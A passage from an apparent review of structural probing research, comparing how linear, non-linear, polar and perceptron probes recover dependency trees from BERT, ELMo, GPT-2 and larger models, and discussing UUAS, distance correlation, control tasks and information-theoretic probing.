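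|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Averages of those vectors, weighted by nearness | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Untrained contextualiser | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4% | 0.88 |
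| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

The chain joins each word to the next and gets almost half the edges right, because many English dependencies link neighbours. Any model that encodes word positions could match it. ELMo's context-free vectors do much worse, since they contain no information about position. Yet the depth probe finds the root in more than half of sentences from these vectors alone, presumably because the root is usually a verb and verbs can mostly be recognised without context.

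The strongest baseline, an untrained contextualiser, passes ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights. The resulting trees are mostly chains with a few simple deviations. This baseline misses 40.2% of the edges, while BERT-large misses 17.5%, less than half as many.

A UUAS of 82.5 still leaves roughly one edge in six wrong, or about three of the 19 edges in a 20-word sentence. The word "approximately" in the PNAS paper's central claim therefore matters, because this score would not support a claim that the map recovers complete trees for most long sentences.

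The scores peak in the middle layers of both sizes of BERT, at layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base and at layers 15 and 16 of 24 in BERT-large. Vigneaux and colleagues also probed between the two steps of each layer in BERT-base and found the peak just after the attention step of layer 8. In GPT-J, a left-to-right model with 6 billion parameters, the peak is nearer the start, after layer 8 of 28.

Vigneaux's group also obtained a UUAS of about 77.6 from the small GPT-2, on the sentences used for tuning the probes. This is close to BERT-base's score, although GPT-2 reads left to right, so its vector for a word contains nothing about the words that follow. When the probe compares "She" with "ate", any information about their connection has to come from the vector for "ate".

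When Hewitt and Manning limited the number of rows in B, and so the number of dimensions the probe could use, accuracy stopped improving at around 64 to 128, far below the 1,024 dimensions of BERT-large's vectors. They found it curious that ELMo and both versions of BERT needed about the same number. Sentence length may be part of the reason. An exact embedding of a tree with n words needs n − 1 perpendicular directions, so 64 dimensions are enough for any single sentence of up to 65 words. But the probe must use the same 64 dimensions for every sentence, and the geometry does not guarantee that one matrix will work for all of them.

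### A stricter test than parsing

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* tests what it calls the "syntax distance hypothesis", that there is a linear transformation of the vectors under which distance encodes parse trees. The hypothesis concerns the geometry of the whole space, and Hewitt and Manning compare it to the earlier discovery that differences between word vectors can encode analogies.

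The structural probe tests a much stricter claim than the claim that someone could train a parser on BERT's vectors. A parser needs to find each word's head word and may use different clues for different relations, while the probe has to use one map for subjects, objects and everything else. The probe must also fit the distance between every pair of words. In the chef sentence, that means 55 distances, compared with the ten edges a parser has to find. Reviewers of the 2019 paper suggested testing directly for head words. Hewitt and Manning agreed that a more flexible probe, such as a deep network, would almost certainly parse more accurately, but replied that it would test a less specific hypothesis.

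Using distances also made the probe less dependent on disputed annotation choices, such as whether the preposition or the noun is the head word of "to the store". Changing the head word alters some edges but leaves most distances in a long sentence roughly unchanged. A model could therefore differ from the treebank on such points and still get a high distance correlation.

Because the hypothesis is strict, confirming it is more informative than confirming a looser one, but if no suitable matrix existed, BERT might still encode trees in some other form. The scores support the hypothesis only approximately. The hypothesis also restricts the form of the map but not how much training it receives. For BERT-large, the unrestricted matrix has more than a million adjustable numbers, all set by training on annotated trees, and a matrix with 64 rows still has 65,536. Hewitt and Manning cite the probe's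 poor performance on the baselines, above all on the word vectors without context and their weighted averages, as evidence that it does not simply learn to parse.

The hypothesis would also help explain how a network makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "The key to the cabinets is", the noun nearest to the verb is the plural "cabinets", but in the tree the subject "key" is one edge from the verb and "cabinets" is farther away. The blog post shows four sentences with a growing number of plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. In the probe's space, subject and verb stayed close together, even when the verb had the wrong, plural form. The probe's trees also contained errors that a parser would not make, such as attaching "the" to a verb. Four sentences are only an illustration. In a much larger test, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025, *Probing Syntax in Large Language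 Models*) found that the probe often fails when related words are far apart.

### Eleven languages and an untrained BERT

Hewitt and Manning's baselines did not include an untrained BERT. Chi, Hewitt and Manning added this baseline in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020). They tested a version of BERT that Google had trained on text in 104 languages, using Universal Dependencies trees in 11 of them. For the baseline, they replaced the weights of its attention layers with random numbers and kept the trained word-piece and position vectors.

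The table gives the UUAS for five of the languages and the average for all 11. For the last column, the probe was trained only on trees from the ten languages other than the test language.

| Language | Chain | Untrained BERT | Probe trained on the same language | Probe trained on the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 | 68.9 |
| French | 46.4 | 61.2 | 81.3 | 76.4 |
| Finnish | 50.1 | 54.9 | 76.3 | 70.7 |
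| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 66.3 | 51.3 |
| Average of 11 | 47.9 | 52.9 | 76.8 | 70.4 |

In English, training raised BERT's score by almost 23 points, about the same as the gap between BERT-large and the untrained contextualiser in the 2019 study. The middle layers, 7 and 8 of 12, were again the best, and 64 to 128 dimensions were again enough.

The last column bears on whether BERT encodes the syntax of different languages in the same way. A probe trained on ten languages and tested on an eleventh achieved about 70% of the improvement over the baselines that a probe trained on the eleventh language achieved. It should have done no better than the baselines if each language had its own, unrelated "syntactic subspace", which is what Chi and colleagues call the part of the space that B preserves. Chinese was the weakest case, at 7 points above the chain.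 Transfer also tended to be better between languages whose subspaces lay at smaller angles to each other.

Shared word order could explain some of this. Adjectives offer a test because English puts almost all of them before the noun, while French puts some before and some after. A probe trained only on English trees recovered 90.6% of the French links in which the adjective came first and 89.8% of those in which it followed. So for this relation, the probe did not simply rely on the adjective coming before the noun.

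For each edge, Chi and colleagues subtracted the dependent's point from the head word's point, which gives an arrow between the two. Plotted in two dimensions, these arrows formed clusters that largely matched the relation labels of Universal Dependencies, such as subject and adjectival modifier. English and French arrows for the same relation tended to fall together. The probe was trained on distances without labels, so it could not have learned the clusters directly from the annotation.

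The authors concluded that multilingual BERT learns "certain linguistic universals". The evidence for a shared encoding is good, but it comes from one network that uses the same weights for all its languages, and such a network can save capacity by encoding them alike. The authors also acknowledge that the 11 languages are not representative of the world's languages.

### A non-linear probe

Nothing about BERT guarantees that it stores syntax in a form a linear map can extract. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, called the restriction arbitrary and tried to relax it without adding parameters. They used the fact that squared distance depends only on dot products:

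‖x − y‖² = x·x − 2x·y + y·y

A kernel is a function that takes the place of the dot product and in effect measures distance after a non-linear transformation. The most successful one in their tests was the radial basis function, which turns the probe's squared distance into

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is a constant that sets the scale. White and colleagues compared the probes on multilingual BERT in six languages. The new kernel raised the UUAS in all of them, from 58.0 to 62.8 in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil. The other kernels they tried brought no consistent improvement. They inferred that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly, and pointed out that the formula resembles the one for attention weights, which also exponentiates a measure of similarity.

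Their own formula casts doubt on the inference. The new distance increases with ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖², so for any given B the linear and non-linear probes rank all word pairs by distance in the same order. They therefore produce the same spanning tree, UUAS and distance correlation. The improvement must come from the training, which arrived at a different B, and a linear probe with that B would recover the same better trees.

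The formula may also explain why training went differently. The new distance can never exceed 2, so it levels off for words that are far apart in the tree, and adjusting them does little to reduce the training error. Training therefore mostly adjusts nearby words, which determine the edges. This is consistent with the fall in distance correlations in English, Finnish and Korean even as the UUAS rose. White and colleagues give the same explanation for the mixed correlations.

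White's team also started from a low linear baseline. They took the vectors from BERT's final layer and used at most 12,000 sentences per language. Their linear probe scored 58.0 in English, while Chi and colleagues had reached 80.1 with the same model. The comparison is rough because the treebank splits differ, but it leaves open whether the kernel would help in the middle layers, where the linear probe does best.

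### Reading the type and direction of a relation

The structural probe cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". Both trees have a verb with two nouns attached, and all the corresponding distances are equal. Even the depth probe would only add that the verb is the head word of both nouns.

Chi's clusters suggested that the missing information might lie in the direction of the arrow between two words. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, noted that this could also help explain the distances, because if the difference between two vectors represents a relation, related words will differ by one such step. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, built a probe to test the idea. Their polar probe is still a single matrix, but it is also trained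 to make the transformed arrows point the same way for the same type of relation and be perpendicular for different types.

For pairs of edges, the added loss penalises the squared difference between the cosine of the angle between their arrows and a target, which is 1 for edges of the same type and 0 otherwise. The total loss is the structural probe's loss plus ten times this one. To classify a new edge, the probe compares its arrow with the average arrow of each relation type in the training data and picks the closest match, whether the two point the same way or opposite ways. The sign of the cosine then shows which word is the head.

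The polar probe study tested BERT-large and two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, on English text from the web. It scored how well angles separate the relation types, with 50% as chance and 100% as perfect. The polar probe reached 95%, the structural probe 74%, and the untransformed vectors 80%. On a randomly initialised model, the polar probe stayed at 50%, so it needs information that training puts into the vectors.

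The labeled attachment score (LAS) is stricter than UUAS, because it counts an edge as correct only if its direction and label are right too. In layer 16, the best layer in all three models, BERT-large scored 70.2, Mistral 60.6 and Llama 2 62.9. BERT-large has about 340 million parameters, a small fraction of the others' size. It probably scored higher because it reads the sentence in both directions, so the larger models' lower scores are poor evidence that they represent less syntax.

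The result for untransformed vectors calls for some caution. Diego-Simón and his co-authors explain it by noting that verbs lie near other verbs and nouns near other nouns, so an arrow already indicates which parts of speech it connects. That is almost enough to identify a determiner's link to its noun, but not to distinguish subjects from objects, since both link nouns to verbs. The structural probe's 74% also seems to conflict with the clusters that Chi and colleagues saw in its space, although the two groups used different models and measured different things.

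The polar probe's two goals also conflict, because an exact tree embedding needs a separate perpendicular direction for every edge, while the polar probe gives all edges of one type the same direction. In "The cat chases the mouse", the two determiners are four edges apart, so their squared distance should be 4. If both are displaced from their nouns by the same step, that squared distance is only 2, the same as between the nouns. No polar probe could therefore reproduce every distance exactly. The spanning tree is still correct because the true edges remain the shortest, which may be why the polar probe's UUAS matched the structural probe's.

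### Differences that the tree distances do not contain

Chi's clusters were one sign that the probe's space holds more than the distances used to train it. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, found another in 13 left-to-right models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained structural probes on ordinary English trees and applied them to sets of three questions:

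- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In each question, the second pronoun and the last verb are one edge apart, so a probe that reproduced only tree distances would give the pair the same value each time. But in every model, at most layers, the actual probe gave a larger value for "him to eat" than for "him eat", and a smaller value for "he ate". The differences were typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

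The extra word "to" could explain the increase, but not the decrease, since "him eat" and "he ate" are both pairs of neighbours. Chen and Chin attribute the pattern to units of clause structure that Chomsky's later theory posits and dependency trees omit. A simpler possibility is that the form "he" and the past tense of "ate" shorten the distance between the two words. To test this, Chen and Chin replaced the model's internal state at "think" or "expect" with its state from the other type of question, leaving the words unchanged. In 8 of the 13 models, the distances shifted as their theory predicted whichever way the states were swapped. In the other five, at least one predicted shift failed to appear or went the wrong way.

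## What the scores measure: edges, distances and a rival parser

Hewitt and Manning scored their probe on edges, with UUAS, and on distances, with the distance correlation. The two scores ranked the models they tested in almost the same order. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) found a case where the better method depends on the score. They trained the same kind of matrix with a standard parsing method. The resulting parser beat the structural probe on UUAS in most languages but had a lower distance correlation in every language.

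### Two ways to train one matrix

Both methods use a matrix B to estimate the distance d(i, j) between words i and j, then draw the minimum spanning tree. They differ only in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

For a sentence s with true syntactic distances t(i, j), the structural probe's loss is the total error over all pairs of words, scaled by the length of the sentence:

(1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | t(i, j) − d(i, j) |

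The rival method is a structured perceptron, which researchers had used for dependency parsing since 2005. Its loss compares whole trees. Let the cost of a tree be the sum of d(i, j) over its edges, let T be the true tree, and let T′ stand for any tree that connects the words. The loss is

cost(T) − min cost(T′)

This is zero when no tree is cheaper than the true one, and positive otherwise.

The faulty predictions for "She ate red apples" in the previous section show the difference. The predicted distance from "red" to "ate" was 1.1 (the true distance is 2), and from "red" to "apples" it was 1.3 (the true distance is 1). The other four distances were correct. The structural probe's total error is therefore 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. The true tree's edges add up to 1 + 1 + 1.3 = 3.3, while those of the shortest tree, which wrongly attaches "red" to "ate", add up to 3.1, so the perceptron's loss is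 0.2. That loss disappears once "red" is at least as close to "apples" as to "ate", whereas the structural probe's loss disappears only when the two distances are exactly 1 and 2.

The structural probe is therefore trained mostly on pairs of words that no edge joins. In a sentence of 20 words, only 19 of the 190 pairs are joined by an edge, so nine tenths of the terms in the loss concern other pairs, and training may improve the distances for those pairs while making the distances along edges worse. The perceptron has the opposite weakness, because its loss doesn't specify how far apart unconnected words should be. The loss would even be zero if B sent every word to the same point, since every tree would then have a total length of zero.

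Hall Maudslay and colleagues call their model a parser, although it has exactly the same parameters as the structural probe. They argue that changing the loss function does not make a model more complex, so anyone who accepts the structural probe as simple enough should accept the parser too. Two of them later renamed it the perceptron probe in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*

### Opposite results

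The experiment used vectors from the last layer of multilingual BERT, along with Universal Dependencies trees in Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. The authors kept at most 12,000 sentences per language, each 2 to 50 words long.

The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. Hall Maudslay and colleagues call the results "not surprising in the least", since each method did better on the score closest to its own loss.

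A parser can recover every edge and still get the distances wrong, because it only has to place connected words near each other and all other words farther apart. Take a sentence of five words whose tree is a chain, with each word joined to the next. Suppose the parser predicts 1 for every pair joined by an edge and 2 for every other pair. (Five points with these squared distances do exist, in four dimensions.) The spanning tree is then perfect and the UUAS is 100. Spearman's correlation compares ranks, and tied pairs share the average of the ranks they occupy:

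| Number of pairs | True distance | Predicted distance | True rank | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 7.5 |

Over all ten pairs, the correlation between the two columns of ranks is about 0.89. The published measure instead computes a correlation for each word, then averages over words and then over sentence lengths. In this example, the correlation is 0.77 for each of the two end words, 0.94 for each of their neighbours and 1 for the middle word, and the average is also about 0.89.

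The penalty grows with length. For a chain of 20 words, the same near-or-far predictions still give a perfect tree, but the correlation drops to about 0.52. This fits the parser's especially poor distance correlations in Japanese and Arabic, which puzzled the authors. Those languages had more Wikipedia articles than any of the others except English, so they should have been well represented in BERT's training data. The authors suspected that sentences in those two treebanks were longer on average.

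To check how much of the gap came from this effect, Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed the correlation, replacing the raw distances with the number of edges between each pair of words in each method's tree. In the chain example, this raises the correlation to 1. In the experiment, it nearly closed the gap in Arabic and Japanese, and the average difference over the nine languages shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour. Almost all of the structural probe's advantage in distance correlation had therefore come from information in the raw distances that its trees do not contain.

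The parser finds more of the true edges than the structural probe, so the distances in its trees should also be more accurate, yet they are practically the same. A possible reason is that some wrong edges distort the distances more than others. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", if a method finds the correct tree except that it links "was" to "store" instead of "chef", nine of the ten edges are right, so the UUAS is 90. But the error changes all 28 distances between the first seven words and the last four, some of them by three edges. Attaching "who" to "chef" instead of "ran" also gives a UUAS of 90, but it changes only ten distances, each by one. If the structural probe's mistakes are more often of the second kind, it could find fewer true edges and still match the parser on distances. The paper does not break down the errors in this way.

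The size of the parser's lead is also uncertain. The 11-point lead was measured on the last layer, where trees are hard to recover, and it might be much smaller in the middle layers, where the structural probe does best. The later paper did choose the best layers, but it scored the parser only on UUAS and the structural probe only on the distance correlation, so those scores can't be compared.

### Does a probe need its own measure?

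"A Tale of a Probe and a Parser" uses its results to criticise how researchers design probes, and states that it is not giving "kudos to BERT". It argues that a probe should be simpler than a model built to perform a task well, but that there is otherwise no reason to design it differently. UUAS was already a standard measure in parsing, and the paper argues that anyone proposing a new measure should justify it and study how it behaves before using it to judge a model. It finds no such justification for the distance correlation and tentatively recommends UUAS, partly because researchers understand it well and partly because it showed a clear difference between the two methods. The second reason is weak, since a measure can separate two methods clearly without measuring the right thing.

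Hewitt and Manning had defended their design as a test of a strict geometric hypothesis. The simplicity of the probe's map cannot support that defence against the parser, which uses the same kind of map, but the two losses still correspond to different hypotheses. The structural probe tests whether some B makes all the distances right, while the parser tests whether some B gives the true tree the smallest total distance. Any B that satisfies the first condition also satisfies the second, but the five-word chain shows that the reverse does not hold. UUAS cannot distinguish these cases and the distance correlation can, so testing the stricter hypothesis requires the distance correlation or a similar measure.

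It is less clear why the stricter hypothesis should matter, because distances that only distinguish near from far would be enough for subject-verb agreement, Hewitt and Manning's main linguistic example.

Their argument that distances depend less on disputed annotation choices is better. Vigneaux and colleagues count 47,332 edges in the *Wall Street Journal* test sentences, of which 5,282 join a preposition to its object. A probe whose trees treated prepositions as Universal Dependencies does, and were otherwise perfect, would miss one edge per prepositional phrase. This difference in convention alone would lower its UUAS by about 11 points, which is as large as the parser's lead in English.

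A reviewer of the 2020 paper raised a different objection. The parser's loss requires the output to be a tree, so one can no longer ask whether the probe "discovered trees organically". The authors agreed but replied that the same is true of the structural probe, which is trained on the same trees converted into tables of distances. The trees, they wrote, "have been obfuscated, to be sure, but they remain in the data."

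They are right that both methods are supervised by trees. However, the parser compares only trees during training, while nothing in the structural probe's loss requires its distance estimates to be jointly consistent with a tree. The correlation computed from the raw estimates is also the only one of the three scores that doesn't require drawing a spanning tree first. If those estimates closely match the true distances, that is evidence of tree-like geometry that a UUAS cannot provide, although the probe was still trained on trees.

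Researchers have not agreed on one measure since. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* uses a Spearman correlation of distances for consistency with previous work, a reason that does not meet the critics' request for a justification. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) adds syntactic structure to existing language models and uses UUAS to measure the effect on the internal states of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Chen and Chin report both scores for their 13 models, with best distance correlations between 0.65 and 0.76 and best UUAS between 56 and 67. Reporting both is the sensible choice because readers can then see when a probe has learned the edges but not the distances, or the reverse.

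### How little an undirected tree says

Both scores also ignore much of what a dependency tree contains, which *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* illustrates by counting possible trees. Without directions or labels, n words can form nⁿ⁻² trees, so a five-word sentence has 5³ = 125. Choosing one of the five words as the root fixes the direction of every edge and raises the number to 625. Giving each of the four edges one of 36 relation labels multiplies this by 36⁴, for a total of 1,049,760,000.

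A tree drawn at random from the 125 contains 40% of the true edges on average, but it would get fewer than 1% right if directions and labels also counted. For a 20-word sentence, a random tree contains only 10% of the true edges on average. Real trees are far from random, though, so a guess based on their common patterns can do better. For each sentence length, the paper's "majority" baseline finds the positions that are most often linked in the training data and always draws the same tree, without looking at the words. On ordinary sentences, the distance correlation of the structural probe on BERT was only 0.078 higher than this baseline's.

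The count exaggerates how much harder the full task is, because nearly all of the increase comes from the labels, and many labels are easy to guess. For example, "the" is almost always a determiner. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) uses this in a linear probe for complete trees. One matrix estimates distances, as in the structural probe. Another predicts each word's relation to its head word from the word's own contextual vector, with "root" as one of the possible labels. The algorithm starts from the word most likely to be the root, repeatedly attaches the nearest remaining word to the tree, and points every edge away from the root. On English sentences, the distance matrix did best around layer 6 of multilingual BERT, with a UUAS of 78, and the relation matrix did best around layer 7, where it chose the right label for 86% of words.

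Over 13 languages, this probe found the correct head word for 67% of words on average, and both the head word and the label for 60%. A full parser built on the same BERT model got 91% and 88%. The full parser trained 183 million parameters, including BERT's own weights, while the probe trained about 127,000 and left BERT unchanged, so the gap does not measure what BERT lacks. Still, 60% is a more modest figure than the scores around 80 that people usually quote for BERT.

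Müller-Eberstein and colleagues agreed with the critics that a probe is more informative the closer it comes to the full parsing task, and they tested their measure on a practical problem. Engineers who want to parse a language with no treebank have to choose another language's treebank to train on. When the team trained on one language and tested on another, the probe's labelled scores correlated at 0.97 with the full parser's, and its unlabelled scores at 0.94. They estimate that choosing between two treebanks by the probe's labelled score would identify the better one 94% of the time. This is the kind of justification that Hall Maudslay's group had asked for, but it supports using the score to choose training data and doesn't establish whether BERT knows syntax.

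### What score would count as knowing syntax?

UUAS can also hide failures on the sentences that matter most because, as Vigneaux and colleagues point out, it weights each grammatical relation by its number of edges. In the *Wall Street Journal* test sentences, six common relations make up 57% of all edges: determiners, noun compounds, adjectival modifiers, subjects, and the two edges of a prepositional phrase. The relation between a noun and the verb of its relative clause, which joins "chef" to "ran" in the chef sentence, has 455 edges. Adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", have 372, and clauses that serve as subjects have 20.

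A probe that got all 847 of these edges wrong and every other edge right would have a UUAS of 98.2. That loss of 1.8 points is smaller than the 2.7-point gap between BERT-base and BERT-large. Yet a tree differs most from a chain of neighbouring words in sentences with several clauses, and edges that link clauses are among those that structural probes recover worst.

*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* asks "what empirical scores constitute knowing syntax?" but does not name a number. It says that even a nearly perfect score on undirected, unlabelled trees would not show a deep understanding of syntax. No threshold on an average score could show that, because the tree that wrongly makes the store out of food in the chef sentence has a UUAS of 90, above BERT-large's average of 82.5. Better evidence would come from scoring the edge between subject and verb in sentences where the noun nearest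 the verb is not its subject.

Diego-Simón and colleagues built such a test from sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves". When a single prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, the polar probe often linked the verb to both nouns, and it produced more wrong parses than correct ones. BERT-large made this error somewhat less often than the left-to-right models.

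## Does the probe find the structure or learn it? Control tasks and information theory

Even on the hardest sentences, a high score could come from what the probe learned in training rather than from syntax encoded in BERT's vectors. Hewitt and Manning trained the structural probe on about 40,000 sentences paired with their correct syntax trees. The probe might have learned to parse from these examples and used BERT's vectors only to identify the words in each sentence.

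Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the vectors lose nothing of the sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Suppose BERT's vector for "was" were just a compressed copy of the chef sentence, with no grammatical analysis. A large network could unpack the copy, parse it and correctly link "was" to "chef", so the probe would get an excellent score even though BERT had only stored the words. A linear map is too weak to parse a sentence this way, but it can still learn something from the treebank, such as which words are usually verbs and so belong near the root.

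### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang train the same probe twice, once on the linguistic task and once on a control task with random labels. The control task draws one label for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. The labels follow no rule of English, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

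selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

The Penn Treebank has 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun and past-tense verb. The control task assigns each word type one of these tags at random, with roughly the frequencies of the real tags. "Chef" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence, and "food" as a past-tense verb. A probe can only guess the control tag of a word that does not occur in the training data.

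For dependency edges, the real task is to pick each word's head from the words in the sentence. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. If "ran" gets the last-word rule, it attaches to "food" in the chef sentence and to the last word of any other sentence it appears in.

The main experiments used vectors from the first layer of ELMo. A linear probe predicted the tags, and a bilinear probe predicted the edges. The bilinear probe scored each pair of words as hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where the matrix A is learned in training, and chose the highest-scoring candidate as the head word. Hewitt and Liang also tried multilayer probes, small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table shows accuracies in percent.

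| Probe | Tags | Control | Selectivity | Edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | – | – | – |
| Bilinear | – | – | – | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on tagging and by more than 21 points on memorising random tags. The gain in tagging may therefore come from the probe's extra capacity. The multilayer probes learned the three arbitrary rules for edges about as well as English dependencies, and even the bilinear probe got 82.4% of the arbitrary edges right.

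These values depend heavily on how one trains the probe. Dropout, a standard technique that blanks out a random part of the input during training, raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 and improved its accuracy on real edges. It barely helped the multilayer probes, but on tagging, cutting their hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

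Hewitt and Liang tested neither BERT nor the structural probe. The bilinear probe is the most similar one in the table, because the structural probe's squared distance, written out in dot products, contains the bilinear score −2hᵢᵀBᵀBhⱼ. The structural probe can probably memorise something too, but the figures 6.6 and 16.7 don't apply to it. The control task for edges wouldn't work for it, because about a third of the word types attach to themselves. This leaves many words unconnected to the rest of the sentence, with no syntactic distance to the other words.

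The structural probe's baselines are better evidence. ELMo's context-free vectors are ideal for memorising facts about word types, but the probe did badly on them, so such memorisation alone cannot explain a UUAS of 80.

### What a control score measures

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task, since no vector contains the random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a result that does not fit this. They compared ordinary probes on GPT-2 with a method that uses GPT-2 itself as the classifier. GPT-2 receives the sentence followed by the word in question and predicts a symbol that stands for the tag. GPT-2 stays frozen, and training adjusts only 200 artificial tokens placed before the input.

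| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random weights | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8, even though it learned the least about tagging by itself. On a GPT-2 with random weights, it hardly beat always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.6%.

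Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the control task. When they randomised GPT-2's weights, accuracy on the random tags dropped for all three methods, so this accuracy depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. Only the probe can learn which random tag goes with each word, but it also has to recognise each word from its vector, which was much easier with the trained GPT-2.

Hewitt and Liang relied on the same fact when they compared ELMo's layers. A linear probe tags words slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there may use it to guess the tag. If so, selectivity partly measures how easily a probe can identify the word.

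This is a problem for properties that depend more on the sentence than on the word. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 19 saved stages in the training of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Selectivity was negative at every stage for a word's depth in the dependency tree and for the linear distance between a word and its head word. The researchers attribute this to word identity being easy to read from the vectors, while depth and distance depend on context. A negative value means only that the random task was easier. It doesn't show that the probe learned syntax itself or that the model has none, and selectivity on both properties rose as the models trained.

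Tasks that amount to recognising words have a related problem. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which covers several recent models, reports that a linear probe halfway through the layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B has a selectivity of 68 points for the inflection of Russian words but only 19 for their lexeme, the dictionary word a form belongs to. The low figure for lexemes is what one would expect if real and random labels both mostly require the probe to recognise the word.

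In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to choosing probes for their selectivity. This favours probes that are bad at memorising, they argue, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They also dispute Hewitt and Liang's explanation of why a multilayer probe often mistook "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang had suggested that the probe was perhaps combining the ending "-s" with signs of a proper noun in a way that ELMo does not. Pimentel's group replied that the multilayer probe still made fewer errors overall, so the simpler probe must misjudge the vectors more often. That reply assumes that the vectors always encode the correct tag, but the probe is meant to test whether they do.

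Control tasks remain in use. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that a representation encodes the property being probed. But high selectivity does not show that a network learned the property from context. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 for part-of-speech tags even on ELMo word vectors that an untrained network had mixed.

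Other researchers adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies internal states from a model's written-out reasoning. Success depends partly on how early in the reasoning a state comes, so the control gives random labels to positions instead of words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count characters, argues that control tasks do not apply to its probes, because a probe could not memorise the answers from word types. Syntactic distance is similar, since the distance between "chef" and "was" changes from sentence to sentence. A structural probe is more likely to rely on the fact that nearby words are often linked, so a control based on position would suit it better than one based on words.

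Researchers can also measure the shortcut directly. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Pythia-410M to predict whether a sentence's verb would be singular or plural from the words before it. In every sentence, at least one noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. A lookup table that used only the last token before the verb was 84.7% accurate, presumably because that token often belongs to a misleading noun. The probe reached about 93%, so only about eight points are evidence of anything beyond the last token.

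### Counting the bits

A probe that has to memorise needs many examples or many parameters. Voita and Titov (2020) turn this into a measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, an efficient code can send that label in −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/4 takes two.

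In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob has no trained probe at the start, so each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain after every block. If the first block has n₁ labels, the total is

L = n₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ log₂ p(yⱼ | hⱼ)

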